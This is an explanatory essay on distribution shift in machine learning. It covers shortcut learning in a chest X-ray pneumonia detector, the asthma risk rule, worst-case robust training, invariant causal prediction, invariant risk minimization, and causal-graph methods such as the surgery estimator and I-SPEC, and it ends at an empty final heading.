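# Who decides which distribution shifts an AI system must stay invariant to

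## Why no model can withstand every shift

A machine learning model is a rule that people fit to examples and then apply to new cases. The rule can be trusted only as far as the new cases resemble the old ones, and they often differ, as when a hospital buys another scanner, a lender enters a new country, or a disease changes its course. A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, where "distribution" means how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Engineers have many methods for keeping a model steady under a shift, but every method requires someone to assume which shifts will come. That choice affects what information the model may use, how accurate it is, and who suffers from its mistakes.

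### A pneumonia detector and a rule about asthma

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using images from the first two. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

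Much of the network's high score came from identifying the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of the gap may arise because Mount Sinai's labels included cases where the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Ranking patients by hospital alone scores 0.861 on the pooled images. Within Mount Sinai and NIH, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 respectively.

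Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Many retellings, including Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, wrongly attribute those heatmaps to the pneumonia detector. The difference matters because a model can encode an attribute without relying on it, as *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) points out. A resampling experiment provides better evidence of reliance. Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With an equal division, the detector scored 0.739 on the training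 hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures have wide margins, but the scores shifted in the same direction for all four unequal cohorts.

Newer networks have not solved the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests on four public X-ray datasets. No network design was consistently robust in those tests, and the datasets explained the failures better than the design did.

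In the mid-1990s, a project on health-care costs compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

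The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The project still rejected the networks. Its members knew how to fix the asthma error, for instance by removing that feature, but nobody could read the networks well enough to find other errors of the same kind. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma pattern again, in a form that an expert could delete or redraw by hand. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

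### Environments, mechanisms and the shift set

An *environment* is a setting that produces data with its own distribution. Mount Sinai and the Indiana network are clearly two environments, but the boundaries within a hospital are harder to draw. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia (41.1% and 32.8% among portable scans). A neural network distinguished the two departments' images without error. Anyone who treats the hospital as one environment is therefore making an assumption about which differences matter.

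A *mechanism* is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. For example, an admission policy is a mechanism that determines whether a patient goes to intensive care, based on facts such as whether the patient has asthma. A *causal graph* uses arrows to show which variables directly influence others. It might have one arrow from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) use such graphs to describe both kinds of failure as a change in one mechanism while the others stay the same. The mechanism that changes is the admission policy in the asthma case and the way each department styles its images in the X-ray case.

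The *shift set* is the collection of distributions under which someone requires a model to keep working. For the pneumonia detector, it might contain the three hospitals in the study, every American hospital, or every hospital, regardless of its scanner. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### Three requirements that share the name "invariance"

Researchers call a model *invariant* when something about it stays the same across the shift set, but they disagree about what must stay the same. It may be the output when a given attribute of the input changes, so that moving the metal token does not change the diagnosis. It may be the relation between the features the model uses and the label, so that a given reading of the lungs means the same chance of pneumonia in every hospital. Or the requirement may be only that the error stays below some bound under every shift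 in the set.

An invented example shows how they differ. Hospitals A and B both look for a shadow on the lung. In both, 70% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia, and nobody without a shadow has it. Shadows appear in 10% of A's patients and 50% of B's. Technicians also put a token on the left or right side of each image, and the left side happens to be associated with pneumonia. The token's position matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients at A and 92% at B, and these rates are the same for sick and healthy patients. The hospitals will accept an error rate of up to 10%.

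One rule diagnoses pneumonia whenever there is a shadow. Moving the token does not affect its answer, and a shadow means a 70% chance of disease at both hospitals. But its error is 3% at A and 15% at B, where more patients have shadows, so it breaks the error bound. Another rule reads only the token. Its error is within the bound, at 5% at A and 8% at B, but its answer flips when someone moves the token, and a token on the left means a 59% chance of pneumonia at A and 86% at B. The shadow rule therefore meets the first two requirements but not the error bound, while the token rule meets only the error bound. If the shift set also includes hospital C, where 10% of patients have a shadow and technicians place the token without regard to the diagnosis, the same token rule breaks the bound too, because its error there is 50%.

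The literature also distinguishes between kinds of invariance. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, shows that an output which stays fixed when an attribute changes must also pass certain tests of statistical independence, but passing those tests does not show how close the output comes to staying fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues define a *stable distribution* as a predictive relation between features and label that is identical in every environment in the set. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) distinguishes this from requiring the features themselves to be equally common everywhere, which causes trouble when the frequency of the label varies, as pneumonia did between Mount Sinai and Indiana. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) separates methods that fix the whole relation from methods that fix only its average, or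 only the error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) notes that a prediction that uses no features can be invariant but has little predictive power.

### The worst case, and why it needs a boundary

The requirement on error has a standard mathematical form. Let f be a rule, P a distribution, and R_P(f) the *risk*, meaning the expected error of f on cases drawn from P. Ordinary training, here called *average-loss training*, picks the f with the smallest mean error on the pooled data. Robust training takes a shift set U and solves

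$$\min_{f}\ \max_{P \in U}\ R_P(f)$$

A rule's *worst-case risk* is its risk on the distribution in U where it does worst. We choose the candidate rule with the lowest worst-case risk.

If U contains all distributions, every rule that outputs yes or no has a worst-case risk of 100%. However patients are drawn, U includes a distribution that gives each one the diagnosis opposite to the rule's output, so the rule is wrong about every patient. Better training cannot help, because such a distribution exists for any rule that training could produce.

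Rules that answer partly at random do a little better. If a rule says "pneumonia" for some image with a probability other than one half, its error exceeds 50% on a distribution that contains only that image, with the rule's less likely answer as the truth. When U is unlimited, the formula's only solution is therefore to ignore the X-ray and toss a fair coin for every patient, which keeps the worst-case error at 50%.

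Correlations do reverse, even though no hospital reverses diagnoses out of spite. Asthma was associated with survival when asthmatic patients received intensive care, and it would have been associated with death if a hospital had started sending them home. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) gives a numerical example. X1 helps to cause Y, which equals X1 plus noise. Y in turn produces X2, which equals β times Y plus noise, and β differs between environments. Where β is 10, the best rule for predicting Y relies almost entirely on X2 and has a mean squared error of about 0.01. In an environment where β is −200, the same rule has an error of about 865. A rule that uses only X1 has an error of 1 in both environments.

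Robust training does not solve the problem if U contains only the training environments. Arjovsky considers training data from β = 10 and β = 20 and proves that, under mild conditions, minimising the larger of the two errors is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of them. A model trained this way still puts a large weight on X2. Robust training therefore protects only against the environments that someone chose to include in U.

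Counting only causal changes is also not enough. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that generalisation can be impossible if nothing limits the interventions (outside changes to the inputs). Different causal models can agree on all the data observed so far and still require different rules once the interventions begin. Arjovsky calls the general problem "unsolvable without assumptions". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that too large a set of environments includes arbitrary labels and makes the goal impossible, while too narrow a set may leave out the shift that matters in use.

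U is therefore part of a system's specification, alongside the task and the measure of error, and it can differ even when the model and the data are the same. Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care patients now receive, and under that care asthma does indicate a lower risk. A doctor uses the forecast to decide whom to admit, which can change the care and make the forecast wrong.

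### What a shift set has to settle

Whoever writes down U must specify what may change. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, call a variable *mutable* if its mechanism is liable to shift, and they show how easy it is to overlook one. Suppose a developer has X-rays from hospitals with different equipment but the same imaging protocols. A method that looks for relations common to all these hospitals may produce a model that works with a new scanner but fails without warning when a hospital takes more of its images from front to back.

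Even with a good all-round training method, someone must still decide which shifts a model should withstand. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal et al., 2021) compared 19 methods across more than 85,000 trained models and found that the best method varied with the dataset and the kind of shift. Many training methods impose a fixed independence condition, and *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no single such condition is valid for every type of shift.

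The size of the change is a separate matter. A warehouse manager may know that demand will rise without knowing by how much. One common approach, which *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) analyses, builds U around a best-guess distribution and uses a number ε to set its size. At ε = 0, U contains only the best guess, and larger values add distributions further from it. Somebody has to choose ε, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examines what happens when the assumed size is too small or too large. If it is far too small, the true distribution lies outside the set and a rival method can do better. Worst-case training has the advantage once the set includes the true distribution, but if the set keeps growing, the performance lost by guarding against changes that never happen outweighs this advantage.

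A developer also has to choose between minimizing the average error and minimizing the worst-case error. In the invented example, suppose hospital C supplies one image in a hundred and A and B share the rest equally. The token rule then has a lower average error than the shadow rule (6.9% against 8.9%) but a higher worst-case error (50% against 15%), so a developer who cares about the average picks the token, and one who cares about the worst case picks the shadow. Arjovsky mostly uses the worst case but concedes that one very noisy environment can dominate the result and hide differences everywhere else. Using the average requires a probability for each future environment, which people can seldom write down. Minimizing the worst-case error also lowers average accuracy, and the patients at C may view that trade-off differently from the patients at A.

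People who agree that the X-ray detector is faulty may still want it to be invariant to different sets of shifts, because they object to different things. Bell and Wang list four possible complaints: the feature is irrelevant to the task, the model fails in other hospitals, a physician would not reason that way, or patients could be harmed.

Some researchers would choose the invariances from data, by collecting examples from several environments and keeping only the relations that hold in all of them. Others want the developer to draw a causal graph before training and mark which mechanisms may shift. A third group would accept an invariance only where it improves measured performance on realistic tests. Still others think the choice should be made by the people who live with the errors and the public authorities that answer to them.

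## The view that data from several environments should decide

Some researchers think that data, rather than developers' opinions, should determine which features are spurious. In their view, some relations are fixed by nature while others vary from place to place, and anyone who collects data from sufficiently varied environments can find out which ones are fixed.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* makes this case by criticizing the routine practice of shuffling data in machine learning, which it calls "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The handwriting samples behind MNIST, a popular collection of digit images, came from different writers working under different conditions. The people who built MNIST shuffled the samples so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of writers, but this discarded the information about what stays the same from one writer to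 the next.

Suppose 80% of the cow photos from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. A network trained on the pooled photos may learn to label any green landscape a cow. A researcher who keeps the photos separated by country can see that the link between cows and grass varies, and can discard it without any theory of what a cow is.

This approach is most attractive when nobody knows which factors the model should ignore. Engineers can build in the invariances they know about, for instance by training on rotated copies of each image. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a network that screened photos of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, and the possible causes included the lighting in the room, worn cameras and inconsistent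 use of eye drops. A developer asked beforehand to list such factors could easily have left out the eye drops. Wang and Veitch want a model to become invariant to them even when the developer knows only which clinic each photo came from.

The principle of independent causal mechanisms, which *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) links to invariance, also gives a reason to expect some relations to hold across environments. If x causes y, the process that turns x into y does not depend on how common each value of x is, so those frequencies can change while the process stays the same.

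### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that some set S\* of the features satisfies the same equation in every environment e:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

Here Y is the label, X is the list of features and μ is a constant. The coefficients γ\* are non-zero only for the features in S\*. The noise ε is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment. The features may have any distribution. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as no environment interferes with Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

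The procedure has three steps:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. Test whether each subset has the same relation to the label in all environments, and reject it if the test fails at a chosen level α, such as 5%. In the faster of two versions, the researcher fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance everywhere.
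3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that passed.

An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Y equals X1 plus noise, X2 equals Y plus noise, and both noise terms have variance 1. Environments A and B differ only in the variance of X1, which is 1 in A and 4 in B.

| Features used | Best prediction of Y in A | Best prediction of Y in B | Result |
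| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 (error 2) | 0 (error 5) | Rejected |
| X1 | X1 (error 1) | X1 (error 1) | Accepted |
| X2 | 0.67 × X2 | 0.83 × X2 | Rejected |
| X1 and X2 | (X1 + X2)/2 (error 0.5) | (X1 + X2)/2 (error 0.5) | Accepted |

Two subsets pass, and only X1 belongs to both, so the procedure returns X1. It drops X2 even though X1 and X2 together predict Y better. Data from A and B cannot show which passing subset is the true set of causes, but if the true set passed, it must contain every feature that all the passing subsets share.

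The guarantee follows directly. Let Ŝ be the set that the procedure returns. A valid test rejects the true set S\* with probability at most α, and whenever S\* passes, Ŝ lies inside it. Hence

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This limits the chance of including a false cause, but not the chance of missing a true one. With a single environment, the data cannot rule out the empty subset, so the procedure returns no features. The same happens if A and B differ only in how X2 arises from Y, because Y then has the same distribution in both. More environments can only add to the causes that are identifiable in principle.

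Peters and colleagues tested their cautious procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets in each of 100 settings. It kept the rate of false selections to the intended 5%, while each rival method reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a rival called LiNGAM.

They also tried the procedure on yeast, using activity levels for 6,170 genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. The procedure predicted which genes influence which others, and the researchers checked each prediction against a deletion they had held back. Six of its eight predictions were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and no rival method got more than two of its top eight right. Eight predictions are few, however, and when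 the researchers loosened one threshold, nine of 21 were correct.

The approach depends mainly on the requirement that no environment interferes with Y. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) makes this assumption explicit and calls it *modularity*. Environments may change the causes of Y, but not the process that produces Y from them. In the asthma case, a new admission policy meets this requirement if the data record who went to intensive care, because the policy changes who gets the care and not what the care does. A new drug that makes the same care more effective violates it. If the data leave out intensive care, the link between asthma and death changes with the policy. The procedure may then find that no subset passes and return nothing, which preserves the guarantee but leaves the hospital without a model.

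*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes several successors, including Causal Dantzig, which estimates the coefficients of the causes directly in linear models, assuming that environments differ by shifts added to the variables. The original procedure also has a practical limit, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. Thirty features give more than a billion subsets, and an image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels.

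### Invariant risk minimization

Pixels are also the wrong things to test because, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out, causation operates between the objects in front of the camera. The paper's method, of the same name, therefore has a neural network learn both the features and the rule that uses them.

The network has two parts. The *representation* Φ turns an input into features, and the *classifier* w turns those features into a prediction, so the whole model is w∘Φ (apply Φ, then w). Let R^e be the expected error in environment e, and E_tr the set of training environments. The aim is a representation for which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once:

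$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in E_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in E_{tr}$$

The problem has two levels. The outer level minimizes the total error, and the inner level requires the classifier w to do at least as well in every environment as any other classifier that uses the same features. For the usual measures of error, this means that the average label for a given feature value must be the same in every environment.

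In the invented example of hospitals A and B, a representation that contains only the shadow qualifies, because a shadow means the same chance of pneumonia at both. One that contains only the token fails, because no single classifier can be best for both hospitals when a token on the left means a higher chance of pneumonia at B than at A.

Solving this problem exactly is difficult, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. The paper therefore proposes a practical version, IRMv1:

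$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in E_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies the prediction. Fixing w loses little, because Φ can do what a classifier would have done. The gradient ∇ is here the rate at which the error in environment e changes as w moves away from 1.0. Unless that rate is zero, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in e, so the squared rate (the term between the double bars) counts as a penalty. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0, IRMv1 reduces to average-loss training.

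If a network reads only the token and the two hospitals supply equally many images, pooled training gives a patient with a left-hand token an 80% chance of pneumonia. That is too high at A and too low at B, so smaller predictions would reduce the error at A and larger ones at B. Both hospitals therefore contribute a penalty, and a large λ pushes the network away from relying on the token.

If the method succeeds, the model can work outside the range of its training data. In one of the paper's linear examples, training for the worst of two environments gives a rule that works for noise levels between those two, whereas invariant risk minimization gives a rule that works at every level. The paper also proves, for linear models, that an invariance found in the training environments extends to all permitted environments if there are enough training environments and they are diverse enough. The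 number required grows with the number of input dimensions, although two were enough in the paper's image experiment. The paper does not prove a similar result for non-linear models such as neural networks.

The theory permits only "valid" changes, defined as those that leave the average of Y, given its direct causes, unchanged and keep the noise in Y within a finite range. So even in the approach that leaves the decision to data, people first limit the set of shifts.

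### Colored MNIST

The paper's best-known experiment uses a dataset that its authors built so that the right answer was known. They gave each MNIST image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so that even a perfect reader of digits could be right only 75% of the time, and colored each image red or green. The color matched the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

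Across the two training environments, color is right 85% of the time on average and shape 75%. When the two disagree, color is the better guess, so a network that minimizes its average error goes by color. The paper reports these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average-loss training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
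| Average-loss training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

Average-loss training did far worse than a coin toss in the test environment. The invariant method scored about 17 points lower than average-loss training did in training, but about 50 points higher in the test. It was still six points below the network trained on gray images, a gap that the paper describes as slight. But the gray network needed someone to know that color was the problem and remove it. The invariant method came close without anyone identifying color as the problem, so this result is good evidence that data can sometimes replace a developer's judgment.

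The experiment also shows that the method depends little on what the features mean, since nothing in the objective favors shapes over colors. If color had matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments and the shape's match had varied instead, the same penalty would have pushed the network towards color. Anyone who holds this view consistently has to accept that outcome, because the point was to keep human opinions about digits and colors out of the decision.

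### Who divides the data

Both methods still depend on human judgment, because they need data that someone has already divided into environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* warns against splitting a dataset at random, since the halves follow the same distribution and comparing them shows nothing. It also warns against splitting on an arbitrary variable, which produces differences but can destroy the relation that the researcher hoped to find.

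Peters and colleagues consider a split safe if it divides the data by something that the label does not influence. A hospital that wants to predict deaths could split its patients by year of admission, but not by length of stay, because death ends a stay. Applying this rule takes causal knowledge, as their own example shows. They used data on 13 attributes of 4,739 American high-school pupils to study which attributes affect whether a pupil earns a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from a four-year college, arguing that this distance was settled before the pupils finished their education. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only two attributes, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree, had a clear effect. The researchers acknowledge that the true answer is hard to verify. Another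 team might have split the pupils by region and obtained a different list.

Software can propose how to divide the data into environments, but *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) notes that some methods do this by clustering the data, and that the resulting groups may not match the real environments.

The user must also know what kind of relation to look for. Both methods look for features that imply the same label everywhere. According to Wang and Veitch, this means finding the causes of the label, and it suits problems where some of the inputs are causes. In the retina example, the disease changes the photo, so the way the disease looks stays fixed. If the disease is more common at one clinic than at another, the same damaged blood vessel implies a different probability of disease at each. A developer who requires features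 to imply the same probability at both clinics may discard the best evidence in the image.

Zhao notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. If color had matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments of Colored MNIST, for example, comparing them would not have taught the network to ignore color.

In the invented case with X1 and X2, the rule that averages the two is invariant across environments A and B and has the lowest error, 0.5, so invariant risk minimization selects it. In a third environment, C, where X1 has variance 1 and X2 equals minus Y plus noise, the error of that rule rises to 3.5, while the error of a rule that uses X1 alone stays at 1. Invariant causal prediction avoids this increase because it had already dropped X2. But if the process behind Y changes in an environment D, so that Y equals minus X1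 plus noise, the rule that uses X1 alone has an error of 5.

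## The view that developers should declare the shifts on a causal graph

Training on data from several hospitals can produce a model that works at similar hospitals without anyone knowing which changes it can withstand. Subbaswamy and Saria object to this and want developers to name the shifts before training, then use a method that guarantees stability under them.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, call a method *declarative* if the user specifies the shifts under which predictions must stay stable. For example, the user might specify changes in how often hospitals take X-rays from front to back. The method then looks for a model that meets this specification. The paper calls a method *imperative* if it extracts invariances from several datasets without the user's input. An imperative method can guarantee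 good worst-case performance at hospitals that look like a mixture of the training hospitals. But its user does not know how the training hospitals differ, or by how much, and so cannot tell whether the model will still work with a new brand of scanner.

Users of declarative methods need enough expertise to foresee the likely shifts. Defenders of these methods reply that imperative methods need assumptions too. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that no amount of data from the training environments can show whether a set of features will stay invariant in a new environment.

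The developer has to say which mechanisms may change but not by how much, so there is no ε to choose, unlike in the robust methods described earlier. The shift set contains every possible change to the listed mechanisms and none to the others. Subbaswamy and colleagues prefer this approach because accurate limits are hard to specify, and a wrong limit can be harmful in fields such as medicine.

### Marking what may change

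Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced a notation for such lists in 2011. A *selection diagram* is a causal graph with extra square nodes, each pointing to a variable whose mechanism may differ in any way between environments. A variable without a square has the same mechanism in every environment.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which is not recorded in the data, can cause both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. These effects on pain are the same in every hospital, but prescribing habits vary, so the square that marks a shift on the causal graph points to aspirin.

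In their 2019 hierarchy paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues mark individual arrows instead. An *unstable edge* is an arrow whose influence may change between environments. Marking every arrow into a variable has the same effect as giving that variable a square, while marking a single arrow leaves the influence of the variable's other causes stable.

Their graph for the X-ray problem has four variables: the hospital department, the style of the image (such as its text, orientation and coloring), the image itself, and pneumonia. Its arrows are as follows:

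- Department influences pneumonia, because some departments treat sicker patients.
- Department influences style, because each department has its own equipment and protocols. This arrow is unstable.
- Pneumonia influences the image.
- Style influences the image.

The data do not record the department.

Checking a model against such a graph requires examining the graph's paths. A *path* is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and it is *active* if it creates a statistical link between them. A variable in the middle of a path normally passes the link along unless the model uses it as an input. If both neighbors on the path influence the variable, however, it blocks the link unless the model uses it or one of its effects as an input.

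A prediction is stable if the label's mechanism is stable and no active path between the inputs and the label contains an unstable edge. In a selection diagram, the equivalent condition is that the label is independent of every square node given the inputs.

A network that uses both image and style fails this test. Style is linked to department, and department to pneumonia, so the network can learn to associate a certain style with a higher rate of pneumonia. That association no longer holds when a department buys new equipment.

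### Conditioning, intervening and computing counterfactuals

The hierarchy paper compares three ways to remove an unstable edge from a prediction.

*Conditioning* means choosing which variables to use as inputs. Most methods that search for invariant sets of features work this way, including the one by Peters and colleagues. The developer can always learn the model from the training data, but may have to discard a lot of information. In the X-ray graph, leaving out style does not help, because the image also reflects the style. The only stable option left is to predict the overall rate of pneumonia for every patient.

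*Intervening* keeps more. The developer imagines that something other than the department had set each image's style, and asks how likely pneumonia would then be. In causal notation this is do(style), and it deletes every arrow into style, including the unstable one. Nobody has to change anything at a real hospital, because each patient keeps the style that the data record. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the resulting model the *surgery estimator*. With Y for pneumonia, Z for the image and X for the style, it is

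$$P(Y \mid Z, do(X)) \propto P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y, X)$$

The first factor is the overall rate of pneumonia. The second is how often such an image appears among patients with and without pneumonia, given its style. Neither factor depends on how departments choose their styles.

An invented example shows the difference. Half of a hospital's patients are on a ward, where 60% have pneumonia, and half are in a clinic, where 20% do, so the overall rate is 40%. The style is the type of scanner, portable or fixed. The ward uses the portable scanner for 90% of its patients, and the clinic uses it for 10%. Portable images show a shadow for 70% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without. The fixed scanner is sharper, and its images show a shadow for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A second hospital is identical, except that its ward uses the portable scanner for 10% of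 patients and its clinic uses it for 90%.

| Image | Patients with pneumonia, training hospital | Patients with pneumonia, second hospital | Surgery estimator at both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portable scanner, shadow | 75% | 42% | 61% |
| Portable scanner, no shadow | 35% | 12% | 22% |
| Fixed scanner, shadow | 74% | 92% | 86% |
| Fixed scanner, no shadow | 3% | 12% | 7% |

A model trained to minimize average loss at the first hospital learns the figures in the first column. At the second hospital, it would predict a 75% chance of pneumonia for patients whose real chance is 42%. Conditioning gives a 40% chance for every image. The surgery estimator still separates likely from unlikely cases and adjusts for the portable scanner's blurrier images.

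A stable prediction is the same at every hospital, but it can be inaccurate for the patients at a particular one. Here it matches the real frequencies at neither hospital, because it gives the frequencies that would hold if the choice of scanner had nothing to do with the department. If the hospitals recorded the department, the developer could use it as an input. That would block the unstable path, and ordinary conditioning would be enough.

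The surgery estimator also works when the label's own mechanism changes, where no set of features is stable. It then drops P(Y) and keeps only P(Z | Y, X). In the example, a portable image with a shadow gets a 70% chance of pneumonia, as if half of all patients had the disease.

In simulations based on the aspirin graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues trained models on data from ten environments and then varied how strongly smoking influenced aspirin use. Ordinary regression had the lowest error for small changes, but its error grew quickly outside the training range. Conditioning and surgery both remained stable, and surgery had the lower error of the two because it could use the symptoms.

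For larger graphs, the surgery algorithm tries every combination of the variables that are not mutable. It uses an existing procedure, the ID algorithm, to check whether the data determine each candidate prediction. It then keeps the candidates that pass and returns the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any model the surgery algorithm returns is stable, and that if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists.

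This approach can fail when hidden variables influence both a mutable variable and the label. Suppose a hospital wants to predict deaths accurately even if its policy on intensive care changes. If unrecorded severity of illness affects both who gets intensive care and who dies, the hospital cannot use its records to separate the effect of the care from the effect of severity. Several causal models fit those records but give different answers, and more records from that hospital would not show which answer is right.

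*Computing counterfactuals* is even more precise, because it can remove one arrow into a variable and leave the others. Suppose pneumonia changes a blood test result by different amounts at different hospitals, while unrecorded frailty affects both the test and the risk of pneumonia in the same way everywhere. Intervening on the test deletes both arrows into it, so the result no longer helps the prediction. A counterfactual method instead estimates what the result would have been without pneumonia. This removes only the unstable arrow, so the adjusted result still carries information about frailty.

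In a linear model, such an adjustment means subtracting one variable's effect from another variable. The developer must therefore assume a mathematical form for the mechanisms, in addition to the assumptions that intervening requires. Even with all these assumptions, the data may not determine the counterfactual.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the more precise operations guarantee a lower worst-case error. They also find that the invariant models researchers usually study do not, in general, have the lowest possible worst-case error. The developer gets a guarantee that the predictive relation will stay the same under the declared shifts, though average accuracy may be lower.

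### I-SPEC: learning the graph and declaring the shifts

Few developers can draw a complete causal graph of a hospital. I-SPEC, the method that Subbaswamy and Saria proposed in 2020, learns part of the graph from data and leaves the choice of shifts to a person. It has three steps:

1. The developer pools the datasets and runs an algorithm that learns a *partial ancestral graph*. This graph shows the causal relations common to all the graphs that fit the data, and leaves the direction of an arrow open where the data do not settle it.
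2. The developer declares the set M of mutable variables. This is the *invariance specification*.
3. An algorithm searches for a set of inputs Z such that the data determine P(Y | do(M), Z), and trains a model of that distribution.

In the second step, the developer chooses which invariances to enforce. The learned graph can help by showing which mechanisms seem to have differed between the training hospitals. But if those hospitals all follow the same imaging protocol, their data cannot show that the protocol might change. If all the data come from one hospital, there are no differences to compare, so the developer has to rely on outside knowledge for the whole list of shifts.

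The first step assumes *faithfulness*, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. Suppose asthma raised the risk of death directly and lowered it by the same amount through intensive care. The data would show no link between asthma and death, and the algorithm could wrongly infer that asthma had no effect on death.

Subbaswamy and Saria tested I-SPEC on predicting which patients die. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe an earlier study that trained a model on one hospital's records to predict deaths within three years. For 68% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test predicted death better than the result did. This timing is useful for prediction within a hospital, but it depends on the hospital's policies and the doctor's preferences. A model that relies on it can fail at another hospital even if the patients are equally ill.

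In the I-SPEC experiment, the researchers simulated a shift in the timing of laboratory tests and used the AUC to measure how well each model ranked patients by risk. I-SPEC learned a model that was robust to this shift without a full causal graph. This is good evidence that the method can deliver what a developer asks for, but weaker evidence that developers will ask for the right things, because the researchers simulated the kind of shift they already suspected.

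### Wrong graphs and unlisted shifts

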